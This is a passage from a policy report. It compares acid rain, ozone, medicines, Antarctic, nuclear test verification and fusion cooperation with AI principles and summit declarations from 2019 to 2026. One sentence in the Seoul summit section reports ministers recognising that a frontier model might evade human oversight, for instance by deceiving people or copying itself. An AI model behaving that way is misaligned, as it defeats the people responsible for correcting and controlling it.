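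The first limits came through a smaller group of states, including Sweden, which declared in Ottawa in March 1984 that they would cut sulphur emissions by 30%. The declaration of this "30% Club" was not binding, but it embarrassed governments that had not joined, and the Helsinki protocol adopted the same figure in 1985. By then West Germany had dropped its opposition to cuts, after reports that its forests were dying. Poland, Spain, Britain, the United States and Yugoslavia did not join the protocol. The Soviet Union joined because the protocol let a state cut the sulphur crossing its borders instead of its total emissions. This was a much easier target for the Soviet Union because the prevailing winds blew most of its sulphur away from its western neighbours.

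A similar declaration on nitrogen oxides achieved little. In Sofia in 1988, twelve governments promised to cut emissions by 30% by 1998, alongside a binding protocol that only required them to stop emissions from rising. Only three did so. Byrne suggests that the two declarations had different results because Scandinavian governments used the one on sulphur to push for a treaty, whereas campaign groups were the main force behind the one on nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides were also harder to control because much of the pollution came from road traffic, and a government can require a few dozen power stations to fit filters much more easily than it can change millions of cars.

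### The computer model behind the 1994 protocol

A uniform 30% cut was simple to negotiate, but it did not account for where pollution did the most damage or where it was cheapest to prevent. The governments' alternative relied on critical loads. A critical load is the largest amount of a pollutant that, as far as scientists know, a lake, forest or other sensitive part of the environment can receive without significant harm. Thin soils on granite have a low critical load for acid, while soils rich in lime can take much more.

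To turn this into national limits, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. In 1994 IIASA called it an important tool for examining cost-effective strategies. The model estimated each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, then used EMEP's calculations to work out where the sulphur would fall. It could then compare the result with a map of critical loads and search for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet a chosen environmental goal.

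The goal in 1994 was to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur that fell on an area and its critical load, the amount it could safely take. If a square on the map received 1,000 units of sulphur and could safely take 400, the gap was 600. Closing 60% of it meant removing 360 units, so the square would still receive 640. The goal was a compromise that would leave many places above their safe level.

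The model's calculations left out the most sensitive 5% of each square because protecting it would have cost too much. Governments then negotiated weaker cuts than the model recommended, also on grounds of cost, but they all largely accepted the figures they were bargaining over. Byrne attributes the model's credibility to close cooperation between the scientists and policymakers who developed it. Negotiators could also compare it with two other models, which made the process look less rigid.

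This is good evidence that governments can learn about a problem from an early step even if they learn little about each other's intentions. The second sulphur protocol needed data and transport models that EMEP had been building since the 1970s. Without them, governments could have agreed on another flat percentage, but not worked out which cuts would protect which lakes.

### Whether the 1985 protocol reduced emissions

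The parties to the Helsinki protocol met the 30% target. That doesn't show that the protocol caused the reduction, because the states that signed may have been the ones that already expected to meet the target. Three studies have used different methods to examine whether the protocol had an effect.

Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, modelled emission cuts as something governments demand, much as consumers demand goods. Their model allowed for voluntary and required cuts and for where each pollutant lands. They tested it on 25 European countries, and it explained the cuts in sulphur well but those in nitrogen oxides less well. The sulphur result fits the view that governments cut emissions largely when it suited them, but it does not measure how much the protocol itself added.

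Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated the protocol's effect directly, accounting for countries' choice of whether to ratify and for other influences on emissions. The countries that ratified cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect. This supports the objection that the agreement was shallow.

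Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a newer technique, the synthetic control method. It compares each country that ratified with a mix of countries that did not, weighted to match the ratifying country's emissions as closely as possible before the agreement. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. According to LSE's summary of the study, after ten years the sulphur dioxide emissions of countries that ratified were on average 22% below those of their comparisons, and the corresponding figure for the nitrogen oxides protocol was 18%. Isaksen argues that earlier studies underestimated the Helsinki protocol's effect.

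The new method deals better with countries that were already on different paths, but it has trouble with sudden shocks. Industrial output in Central and Eastern Europe fell sharply in 1989 and 1990, within the ten years that Isaksen studied, and emissions fell with it. A comparison with countries that had no such collapse could credit the protocol with reductions that came from factory closures. West Germany raises a similar problem. According to AirClim's *Looking back over 40 years*, legislation of 1983 led to almost 200 desulphurisation plants at West German power stations by 1990. The Helsinki protocol can't have prompted this legislation, which came two years earlier, although the legislation may have made West Germany more willing to sign.

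The estimates range from no detectable effect to a reduction of about a fifth. The lower end seems easier to reconcile with the West German legislation and the collapse in the east, but the protocol quite possibly had a moderate effect on some hesitant governments. Its contribution to cleaner air is much less certain than EMEP's contribution to the 1994 protocol.

### Ozone: binding cuts, then a common fund

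The treaties on the ozone layer followed a different order. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy that ozone. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required governments to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs. A resolution at the same conference called for talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target date. In May 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

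Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries ten more years to comply. The Vienna conference had already scheduled the talks, which probably made the protocol quicker to negotiate. But the news from Antarctica would have given governments a reason to act even without a convention.

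Funding came last, in June 1990, when the parties met in London, agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000 and set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into the fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another chemical. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had held back because of the cost, but they joined within about two years. The fund's committee has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries, so the countries that pay cannot decide alone how to spend the money.

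The binding cuts created the need for the fund. Once governments had agreed to stop using CFCs, they could list the factories that had to change and estimate the cost. Before that, donors would have had little idea what they were paying for. The fund also gave China and India a reason to join, which a declaration of shared concern could not have done.

### Medicines: common standards without a treaty

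After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, many governments began to require more evidence that new medicines were safe. They wrote their rules separately, so by the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a medicine in several markets often had to repeat animal studies and clinical trials to satisfy different regulators. The repetition cost money, delayed treatments and used animals and volunteers in tests that might add nothing new.

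The European Community began to align its members' requirements in the 1980s. In April 1990 six parties, a regulator and an industry association each from Europe, the United States and Japan, met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The World Health Organization attended as an observer. The founders signed no treaty, and the international federation of drug manufacturers provided the secretariat.

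An ICH guideline goes through five steps:

1. An expert group drawn from regulators and industry drafts a technical document until its members agree.
2. The ICH members confirm that they have reached consensus, and the regulators endorse the text as a draft guideline.
3. Regulators publish the draft in their own regions, collect comments and revise it together.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline. Industry has no vote at this point.
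5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect through its own national or regional rules.

A guideline is not binding until the last step, and even then its legal force depends on each region's own law. A regulator can still reject a medicine that followed every guideline, so governments can standardise the evidence they receive without giving up control over which medicines to approve. A regulator may also adopt a guideline years after approving it at the ICH.

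The early guidelines addressed specific differences between regulators. One set six months as the minimum for the longest toxicity studies in rats, where some regulators had asked for twelve. A 1996 guideline on good clinical practice set common rules for running trials, including informed consent and reliable records. If a trial in Japan followed these rules, an American regulator had less reason to dismiss its data over how it was run.

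In 2000 the ICH agreed on a common format for medicine applications, the Common Technical Document. It has five parts, which cover regional paperwork, summaries, the quality of the medicine, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical studies. Only the regional part is meant to differ between authorities. Companies no longer had to rearrange the same evidence for each authority, though they sometimes still had to supply extra analyses. Europe and Japan made the format compulsory in 2003.

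The ICH became an association under Swiss law in 2015 and opened its membership to more regulators. Brazil's and South Korea's joined in 2016, and China's in 2017. A regulator has to apply a few basic guidelines before it can join, and then has several years to adopt more. Downs and colleagues recommended a similar route in 1998, starting with a small, willing group and expanding it later. China had played almost no part in writing the original rules, but it had strong reasons to join because its government wanted new medicines to reach Chinese patients sooner and Chinese companies to sell abroad.

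Industry's role has attracted the most criticism. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that the ICH had loosened some toxicity testing and presented the change as scientific progress, when it also saved companies time and money. Company experts help write the drafts, and a requirement left out of a draft doesn't come up for a vote. Other critics feared that poorer countries would copy standards their own manufacturers could not meet, and that cheap medicines would disappear as a result.

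Defenders of the ICH reply that regulators could not write sensible rules without the companies, which run most of the tests and hold most of the data on what the tests can detect. Only regulators adopt the final text, and anyone can comment on the draft. Shorter studies also spare animals if the extra months rarely reveal anything.

The reply is convincing about the need for industry's data, but less convincing about the need to include industry in the drafting group. Regulators could obtain the data and still write the first draft themselves. It is also hard to find out afterwards whether a shorter test missed something, because nobody runs the longer one for comparison. AI evaluators have a similar problem, since they depend on developers for access to the models and for much of the knowledge of how the models work.

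### What differed between the cases

| | CERN | Air pollution | Ozone | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Resolution, provisional joint planning, treaty, laboratory | Statement, joint monitoring, weak treaty, binding cuts | Weak treaty, binding cuts, common fund | Shared standards, later a common file and more members |
| Who paid | Members, by national income | Members for the monitoring; each country for its own cuts | Industrialised countries helped developing ones | Mostly companies, which saved on repeated tests |
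| What others could measure | Payments and the machine's performance | Tonnes of sulphur and where they fell | Production and trade in listed chemicals | Whether a regulator accepted the common tests and file |

Governments did not go from statement to standard to joint research in any of these cases. At CERN, they were paying for joint planning less than two years after the UNESCO resolution. Cooperation on acid rain came closest to a gradual sequence, but the shared measurements came before the treaty, and governments needed them to write the more demanding rules. Medicines regulators started with shared standards and did not go on to joint research.

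The trust the parties needed also depended on who bore the costs. At CERN, all the members wanted the machine, and a member that stopped paying would lose its vote and could lose its membership. Companies had a commercial reason to follow the medicines guidelines. Cooperation on sulphur was harder because a country that paid for filters often protected its neighbours' lakes more than its own. Sulphur limits came later and met more resistance, and researchers still disagree about whether the first limits made any difference.

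Measurement helped when one country had to rely on another's conduct. A government could estimate a neighbour's sulphur emissions from its fuel use and compare the estimate with samples from monitoring stations. CFCs came from fairly few factories, so production figures were reasonably easy to compile. The danger that an AI model poses has no comparable unit. If governments want limits on AI that others can check, they may first have to agree on how to measure the problem, as the acid rain scientists did.

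## Research and measurement shared by Cold War rivals, from 1957

CERN's founders were mostly allies, and the sulphur monitoring of the 1970s revealed little that an enemy could use. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on subjects much more closely related to their weapons. They shared observations of the Earth, measured each other's nuclear explosions and began designing a fusion reactor together. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material from theft.

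### The Geophysical Year and the Antarctic Treaty

The International Geophysical Year was a campaign to measure the Earth, its atmosphere and the Sun's effects on them. It ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958, when scientists expected a peak in sunspots. It began as a 1950 proposal for a new Polar Year, modelled on one held in 1932–33, according to an *Editorial Note* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. As more countries joined, some objected to studying only the polar regions, and the organisers widened the plan.

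Members of the organising committee represented scientific unions, not countries. This helped the Soviet Union, which did not belong to the parent council, join through several subsidiary bodies of which it was a member. Each country planned and paid for its own expeditions, so the Year had no common fund. Countries sent their observations to world data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union each had one, so neither had to rely on the other's archive.

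Estimates of participation in the International Geophysical Year differ widely. *The International Geophysical Year*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives nearly 300,000 scientists from 67 countries, while Lipuma's *Celebrating the 65th anniversary of the International Geophysical Year* (2022) gives 10,000 from 60. The figures may cover different groups of people.

Some of the research was close to military work. In October 1957, as part of the International Geophysical Year, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed as an intercontinental missile. Scientists abroad could track the satellite, but the Soviet Union kept the rocket's design secret.

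The main difficulty in Antarctica was territorial claims. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. The countries taking part in the International Geophysical Year agreed informally that their expeditions would not affect anyone's claim. In 1956 and 1957, American meteorologists spent the winter at a Soviet station and Soviet meteorologists at an American one, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

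The expeditions also caused alarm. A policy paper in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* describes Soviet stations on land that Australia claimed, and evidence that the Soviet Union meant to stay after the Year ended. On 3 May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries with Antarctic programmes in the Year, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate. Eisenhower (1958) explained in his *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* that the Year would end that December and he wanted the cooperation to continue.

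The twelve countries signed a treaty on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and preserves freedom of research "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". It leaves existing territorial claims as they were and rules out new ones. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.

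The original parties to the Antarctic Treaty may send observers to any station in Antarctica at any time, and to ships while they unload. Countries that join later have this right, and a vote on how the continent is run, only while they carry out substantial research there, for example by building a station.

The Year clearly influenced the treaty's wording and its list of founders, but the idea of a settlement was older. In 1948 the United States had suggested that several countries govern Antarctica jointly, and the Chilean lawyer Julio Escudero had proposed freezing all claims for five years. Neither plan won agreement. In February 1956, more than a year before the Year began, India suggested banning nuclear explosions there, according to *Cold Calculations*, a history of American policy on the continent.

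Escudero was one of Chile's signatories to the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. By then governments had seen that scientists could work across disputed land without weakening anyone's claim to it. The Soviet Union had also built stations in Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, and nobody could remove them. The research therefore probably made a settlement both easier to reach and more urgent.

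The United States announced its first team of inspectors in 1963. From 1971 to 1989 it made seven inspections, all of which included Soviet stations. Two of these, in 1980 and 1983, took place during some of the worst years of the late Cold War. American instructions from the early 1960s, published by the Office of the Historian, show that the right of access had limits. Staff could let a foreign observer look at a secret document only closely enough to see that it was a document.

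Antarctic inspections have continued since the Cold War. In 2012 the United States and Russia sent a joint team, the first for either country, according to the U.S. State Department (2012). In 2020 an American team inspected a Chinese station under construction, as the team's leader recalls in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*.

Adding new rules for Antarctica is harder, because every country with a vote must agree. In May 2026 China and Russia blocked stronger protection for emperor penguins, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026).

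### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, though both governments said they would respect the limit. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and argued that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough from abroad.

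The usual method was seismic. An explosion sends waves through the ground, as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record them. Scientists estimate the yield (the energy released) from the size of the waves. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, described a problem with these estimates in the *Executive Summary* of its report on test ban verification. The formula for converting wave size into kilotons came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot and partly molten rock absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits the energy well, so without a correction a Soviet test looked much bigger than it was.

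Scientists expressed the remaining uncertainty about a yield as a factor. If the best estimate is 150 kilotons and the factor is 2, there is a 95% chance that the true yield is between 75 kilotons (150 ÷ 2) and 300 kilotons (150 × 2).

| How the United States could measure a Soviet test | Factor | Range around an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, by the methods then in use | 2 | 75 to 300 |
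| Seismic, with newer methods added | About 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic, after calibrating the Soviet site | About 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Cable beside the bomb | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

Combining several seismic methods reduces random errors in estimates of an explosion's size. Three independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 give a combined factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But combining methods does not remove the error caused by the rock at the site, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. To remove that error, scientists need to calibrate the site by recording explosions there whose size they know from another source.

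The Office of Technology Assessment rejected the idea that an uncertainty factor of 1.3 lets a country cheat by up to 30%, because the country cannot know whether random error will raise or lower the estimate of its test. Suppose a country tests at 200 kilotons, and its rival objects whenever an estimate exceeds 195. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one test has about a 57% chance of producing an objection. Over three tests, the chance of at least one objection rises to about 92%.

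The Reagan administration preferred to measure a bomb's yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the spreading shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, so its working part gets shorter. Instruments on the surface time how quickly this happens, and scientists can work out the yield from the speed of the wave and the properties of the rock. The host country has to announce each test and let foreigners bring their equipment to the site. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because the cable has to be in place before the explosion.

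Private scientists had reached the Soviet test area first. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size to help calibrate the stations, and instruments 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of only 10 tons. In April 1988 American and Soviet scientists set off a similar explosion in Nevada. The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept American instruments near its main test site, but it could not settle the dispute over the treaty because the American government wanted measurements beside the bombs.

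Officials and weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to discuss the problem. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to compare the methods on real explosions. The two governments agreed to the plan in December and signed the detailed terms in Moscow in May 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

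Each side had to show the other a working test site, the local geology and the yield of one bomb. The cable was a greater security risk, because it can pick up electrical signals from the explosion that contain clues to the bomb's design. Later rules provided for devices to block these signals, so each country could check how powerful the other's bomb was without learning how it worked.

After the second test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and unintrusive and said it hoped the Soviet Union would accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol that allowed both seismic and cable measurements of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it came into force on 11 December.

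The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with bringing about ratification. This is plausible, because verification was the stated obstacle and the protocol used the methods the two countries had tried together. But relations were also improving quickly, so ratification might have followed without the experiment, perhaps later or on weaker evidence.

The effect on testing itself was small. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. Random error in the estimates could explain these, since half of all tests at exactly the limit should appear to exceed it. Statistical studies found the Soviet record consistent with compliance. The limit was therefore shallow by the measure that Downs and colleagues proposed. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, before the treaty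 came into force, so the new checks came too late to affect its testing.

The technical case for the American insistence on cables was also weak. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could become about as accurate as CORRTEX, once CORRTEX had confirmed the yields of a few calibration tests, and would not require foreigners at every explosion. It also observed that past judgements about verification had depended partly on how much people wanted the treaty, which suggests that a government opposed to an agreement can keep asking for better measurements.

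The same office outlined a gradual way to lower the limit. The two countries could first ban tests above 10 kilotons while building a network designed to detect tests of 1 or 2 kilotons. Once they knew how well the network worked, they could lower the limit to match. They never tried this. Both governments stopped testing in the early 1990s, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has not come into force.

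Participants valued the personal contact. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered "interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists" the main result. In 1992 he became Russia's minister of atomic energy, which gave him authority over the laboratories that American scientists wanted to work with.

### ITER: from a summit statement to a machine

ITER is a large experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. ITER will use magnets to hold extremely hot hydrogen in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak, a design that Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s.

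The joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued in Geneva on 21 November 1985 had thirteen points. In the last, they advocated "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion. As ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* points out, the other subjects ranged from nuclear war to television coverage of sport, so a reader at the time could easily have thought the fusion point was filler.

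But scientists had prepared for it. When Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a tokamak in the late 1960s, British physicists took their own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed the result. From the late 1970s, Soviet, American, European and Japanese teams worked under the International Atomic Energy Agency to study a possible joint reactor. According to ITER, leading fusion scientists on both sides had wanted a political initiative for years. One of them, Evgeny Velikhov, knew Gorbachev well and helped put fusion on the agenda.

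The statement led the same four parties to agree, about a year later, to design the machine together, and they started in 1988. Russia took the Soviet Union's place after 1991. The partners completed a design in 1998 but would not build it because it was too expensive. Congress withdrew American funding, and the United States left the project. The remaining partners planned a smaller machine at roughly half the cost and approved the design in 2001. The United States returned in 2003, China and South Korea joined the same year, and India joined in 2005.

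The partners next disagreed over where to build the reactor. France and Japan both wanted it, and the partners chose France in 2005 only after Europe had compensated Japan. Europe agreed that some of the parts it was responsible for, worth about 10% of the construction cost, would be bought from Japanese suppliers. It also accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution justified, according to a European document published by EU Monitor.

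Ministers signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, exactly 21 years after the Geneva statement, and it came into force in October 2007. Europe, as host, pays about 45% of the construction costs and the six other members about 9% each. All seven have full access to the results. A member other than the host may leave after ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction.

The members contribute mostly in kind. A government orders parts from its own companies and ships them to France. Each part has an agreed value, and the member receives credit for that value even if the part costs twice as much to make. This protects the other members from one supplier's rising costs. Politicians like the arrangement because the money stays at home and their companies learn to build fusion equipment.

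But dividing production among ITER's members makes the reactor harder to build. Several members made the same kinds of superconducting wire because each wanted the experience, whereas a single buyer would have chosen fewer suppliers. Parts from different countries also must fit together very precisely. In 2022 ITER announced faults in sections of the reactor chamber and in cooling pipes, and the repairs took years.

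In 2006 ITER's partners expected construction to take ten years and cost less than €5 billion. Under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the machine will start using its full fusion fuel in 2039. The managers put the new plan's extra cost at about €5 billion, and the total is now well above €20 billion. No exact total exists, because each government pays its own suppliers and the same part costs different amounts in different countries. In 2018 an American official estimated the total at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure.

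ITER is still the clearest case of a joint statement leading to a machine that rivals paid for together. The leaders' approval gave existing scientific plans staff and a design budget. But Congress withdrew the United States when the cost grew, and the partners took two decades to agree on construction. AI systems change so quickly that a shared computing centre built on this timetable would be obsolete long before it opened.

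### Contracts between weapons laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium at sites across Russia. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, guards and fear of the police. It was designed to keep foreign spies out and was less suited to stopping an unpaid employee from carrying uranium home. Many sites lacked accurate records of how much material they held.

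The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992, and their scientists soon began joint experiments in basic physics. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, both sides trace this cooperation to the 1988 test measurements and the talks that followed. Meanwhile, the American government was trying to improve security through formal agreements with Moscow, but progress was slow because Russian officials did not want American inspectors near weapons material.

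In 1994 the US Department of Energy let its laboratories try a more direct approach, signing contracts with Russian institutes for specific pieces of work, such as fitting radiation detectors at the doors of one building. Russian staff did most of the work, often with Russian equipment, and were paid on delivery. The Russian institute kept control of its site, and the American laboratory could see whether it was getting what it had paid for. The first contracts were small, and successful ones led to larger contracts at more sensitive sites.

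Teams bricked up windows, installed alarms and cameras, replaced paper ledgers with computer records, and measured what was actually in the containers. By early 2001 the programme, which by then included the formal government projects, had installed complete or partial systems for about 192 of an estimated 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material. Good relations between scientists had not persuaded the Russian ministry to open the most secret sites, and American auditors found that Russia was refusing access to about 100 buildings on security grounds.

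Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in 2005 to speed up the work, and the two countries completed most of the planned improvements by the end of the decade. Russia gradually became less willing to be an aid recipient. In 2013 it let the main agreement behind American assistance expire, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, both governments reduced contacts between their nuclear specialists, and that December Russia told American officials that it would end most of the joint security work on its territory. In 2016 it also suspended an agreement on nuclear research.

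The alarms and fences stayed when the Americans left, and many of the Russian specialists had learned to maintain them. But Americans can no longer check whether the equipment still works or whether Russia pays for repairs, so it is unknown how much of the improvement has lasted.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The rivals could share work when they could separate what the other side needed to know from what they wanted to hide. A cable could measure the force of a bomb without revealing its design, and a laboratory could count containers of plutonium without discussing warheads. Research on magnetic fusion was also safer to share than research on laser fusion, which is closer to the physics of a hydrogen bomb.

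This separation is harder for AI. If foreign evaluators test whether a model can help make a weapon, their questions may reveal dangerous knowledge, and their results may show a rival which skills the model has gained. Governments could more easily compare methods on an older, public model, much as the Soviet Academy calibrated its site with ordinary explosives. But they could only learn whether a method works on the newest models by testing it on one of them. The American and Soviet governments agreed to a comparable test in 1988, but on a type of weapon that they had already exploded hundreds of times.

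Scientists often started the cooperation, but they needed political permission once it involved anything secret. The Geophysical Year's committee could plan measurements without negotiations between presidents. An American environmental group could place seismometers in Kazakhstan because the Soviet authorities allowed it, even though the Reagan administration was pursuing a different policy. Lowering a foreign cable beside a nuclear bomb required orders from both governments. Such an order is a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes, though by 1988 Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed their missile treaty and had less need to prove their intentions.

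Warm relations do not fully explain which projects went ahead and which lasted. The Geophysical Year began less than a year after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, and Antarctic inspections continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Russia remained a member of ITER despite the breakdown in relations after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a large Russian magnet reached the site in early 2023. The laboratory programme, however, lost most of its work within months despite years of good personal relations.

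The difference is probably what each government would have lost by stopping. A country that left the Antarctic Treaty would have given up its right to inspect the others. If Russia had left ITER, it would have lost access to a machine it had spent years helping to build, and the other members would have had to replace the parts Russia supplied. The laboratory programme depended on American money and Russian permission, and by 2014 Russia could pay for its own guards. A US–China dialogue on AI would be similarly easy to end if it consisted only of meetings between experts.

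## AI principles and summit declarations, 2019 to 2026

Governments began to cooperate on AI by agreeing on principles, the easiest step open to them. From 2019 to 2026 they published a series of texts with much the same vocabulary but very different groups of signatories. The texts also differ in their verbs, which show what a government has undertaken to do. For example, a government that "resolves" to do something has at least named a task, while one that "takes note" of a document has only acknowledged that it exists.

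### Principles before the summits

In May 2019, the OECD adopted the first AI principles negotiated between governments. Its 36 members and six other countries agreed to "promote and implement" them. Five principles cover how people who build and use AI should behave, such as keeping systems safe and secure and answering for how they work. Five recommendations cover what governments should do, such as investing in research and training workers. The whole agreement is an OECD recommendation, which is not legally binding, but members expect each other to make a serious effort to follow it.

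In June 2019 the G20 adopted the OECD's five principles almost word for word. This brought in China, India and Russia, which had not endorsed the OECD text. The G20 ministers supported the principles, which cover what developers should do, but only took note of the recommendations for governments.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more influence than the online observatory it opened in 2020 to record national AI policies. The OECD revised the definition in 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both contain versions very close to it.

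UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States had left the organisation and took no part. Parts of the text are unusually specific, including a rule against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Member states agreed to apply the Recommendation voluntarily and to report on their progress every four years, and UNESCO has since helped dozens of countries review their laws and institutions. But nobody has the authority to find that a government's cameras amount to mass surveillance, so even the specific rules work only if governments choose to follow them.

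The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies and other organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They called on these organisations to test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The governments themselves promised little beyond further work on the code.

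That further work produced a reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it handles risks, security, incidents and related matters, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, most of them American or Japanese. The common format makes the answers easier to compare, much as the Common Technical Document did for medicine applications. Unlike a medicines regulator, which can reject an application, the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

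### The summit declarations

In November 2023 the British government held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later.

The signatories resolved to work together on safe and trustworthy AI, "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. They did not commit to any limits, and on frontier risks they agreed only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

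The summit started the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, and Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the same time. On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing models before release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies. China was not included. Progress on testing was slow at first. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers who had agreed to give Britain's institute access to models before release had not yet done so.

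The leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. Much of it endorses earlier work. The leaders welcome the updated OECD principles and acknowledge a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The most practical accompanying document was the statement of intent on safety science, which led to the network of institutes.

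The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further on risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they recognised that a frontier model might become able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They also planned to develop proposals, in time for the next summit, on when a model's risks become severe enough to need action. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

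That summit was held in Paris in February 2025, and its statement contained no such thresholds. The French hosts gave more space to jobs, energy use and AI that serves the public interest. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories to the Paris statement, including China, India and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The main follow-up was a foundation for public-interest projects, Current AI, which started with $400 million in pledges.

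India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (IANS, 2026, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). The United States and Britain were among the endorsers again. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed the text, which suggests that it contained little that any country would object to.

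The governments mostly "take note" of or "recognize" things that others may choose to use, including a charter on access to AI resources, a network of scientific institutions, and a shared collection of safety tools and tests called the Trusted AI Commons. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages.

### What changed between Bletchley and New Delhi

One sentence from the first declaration seems to reappear in the fourth in a much weaker form. At Bletchley, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". The corresponding passage in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

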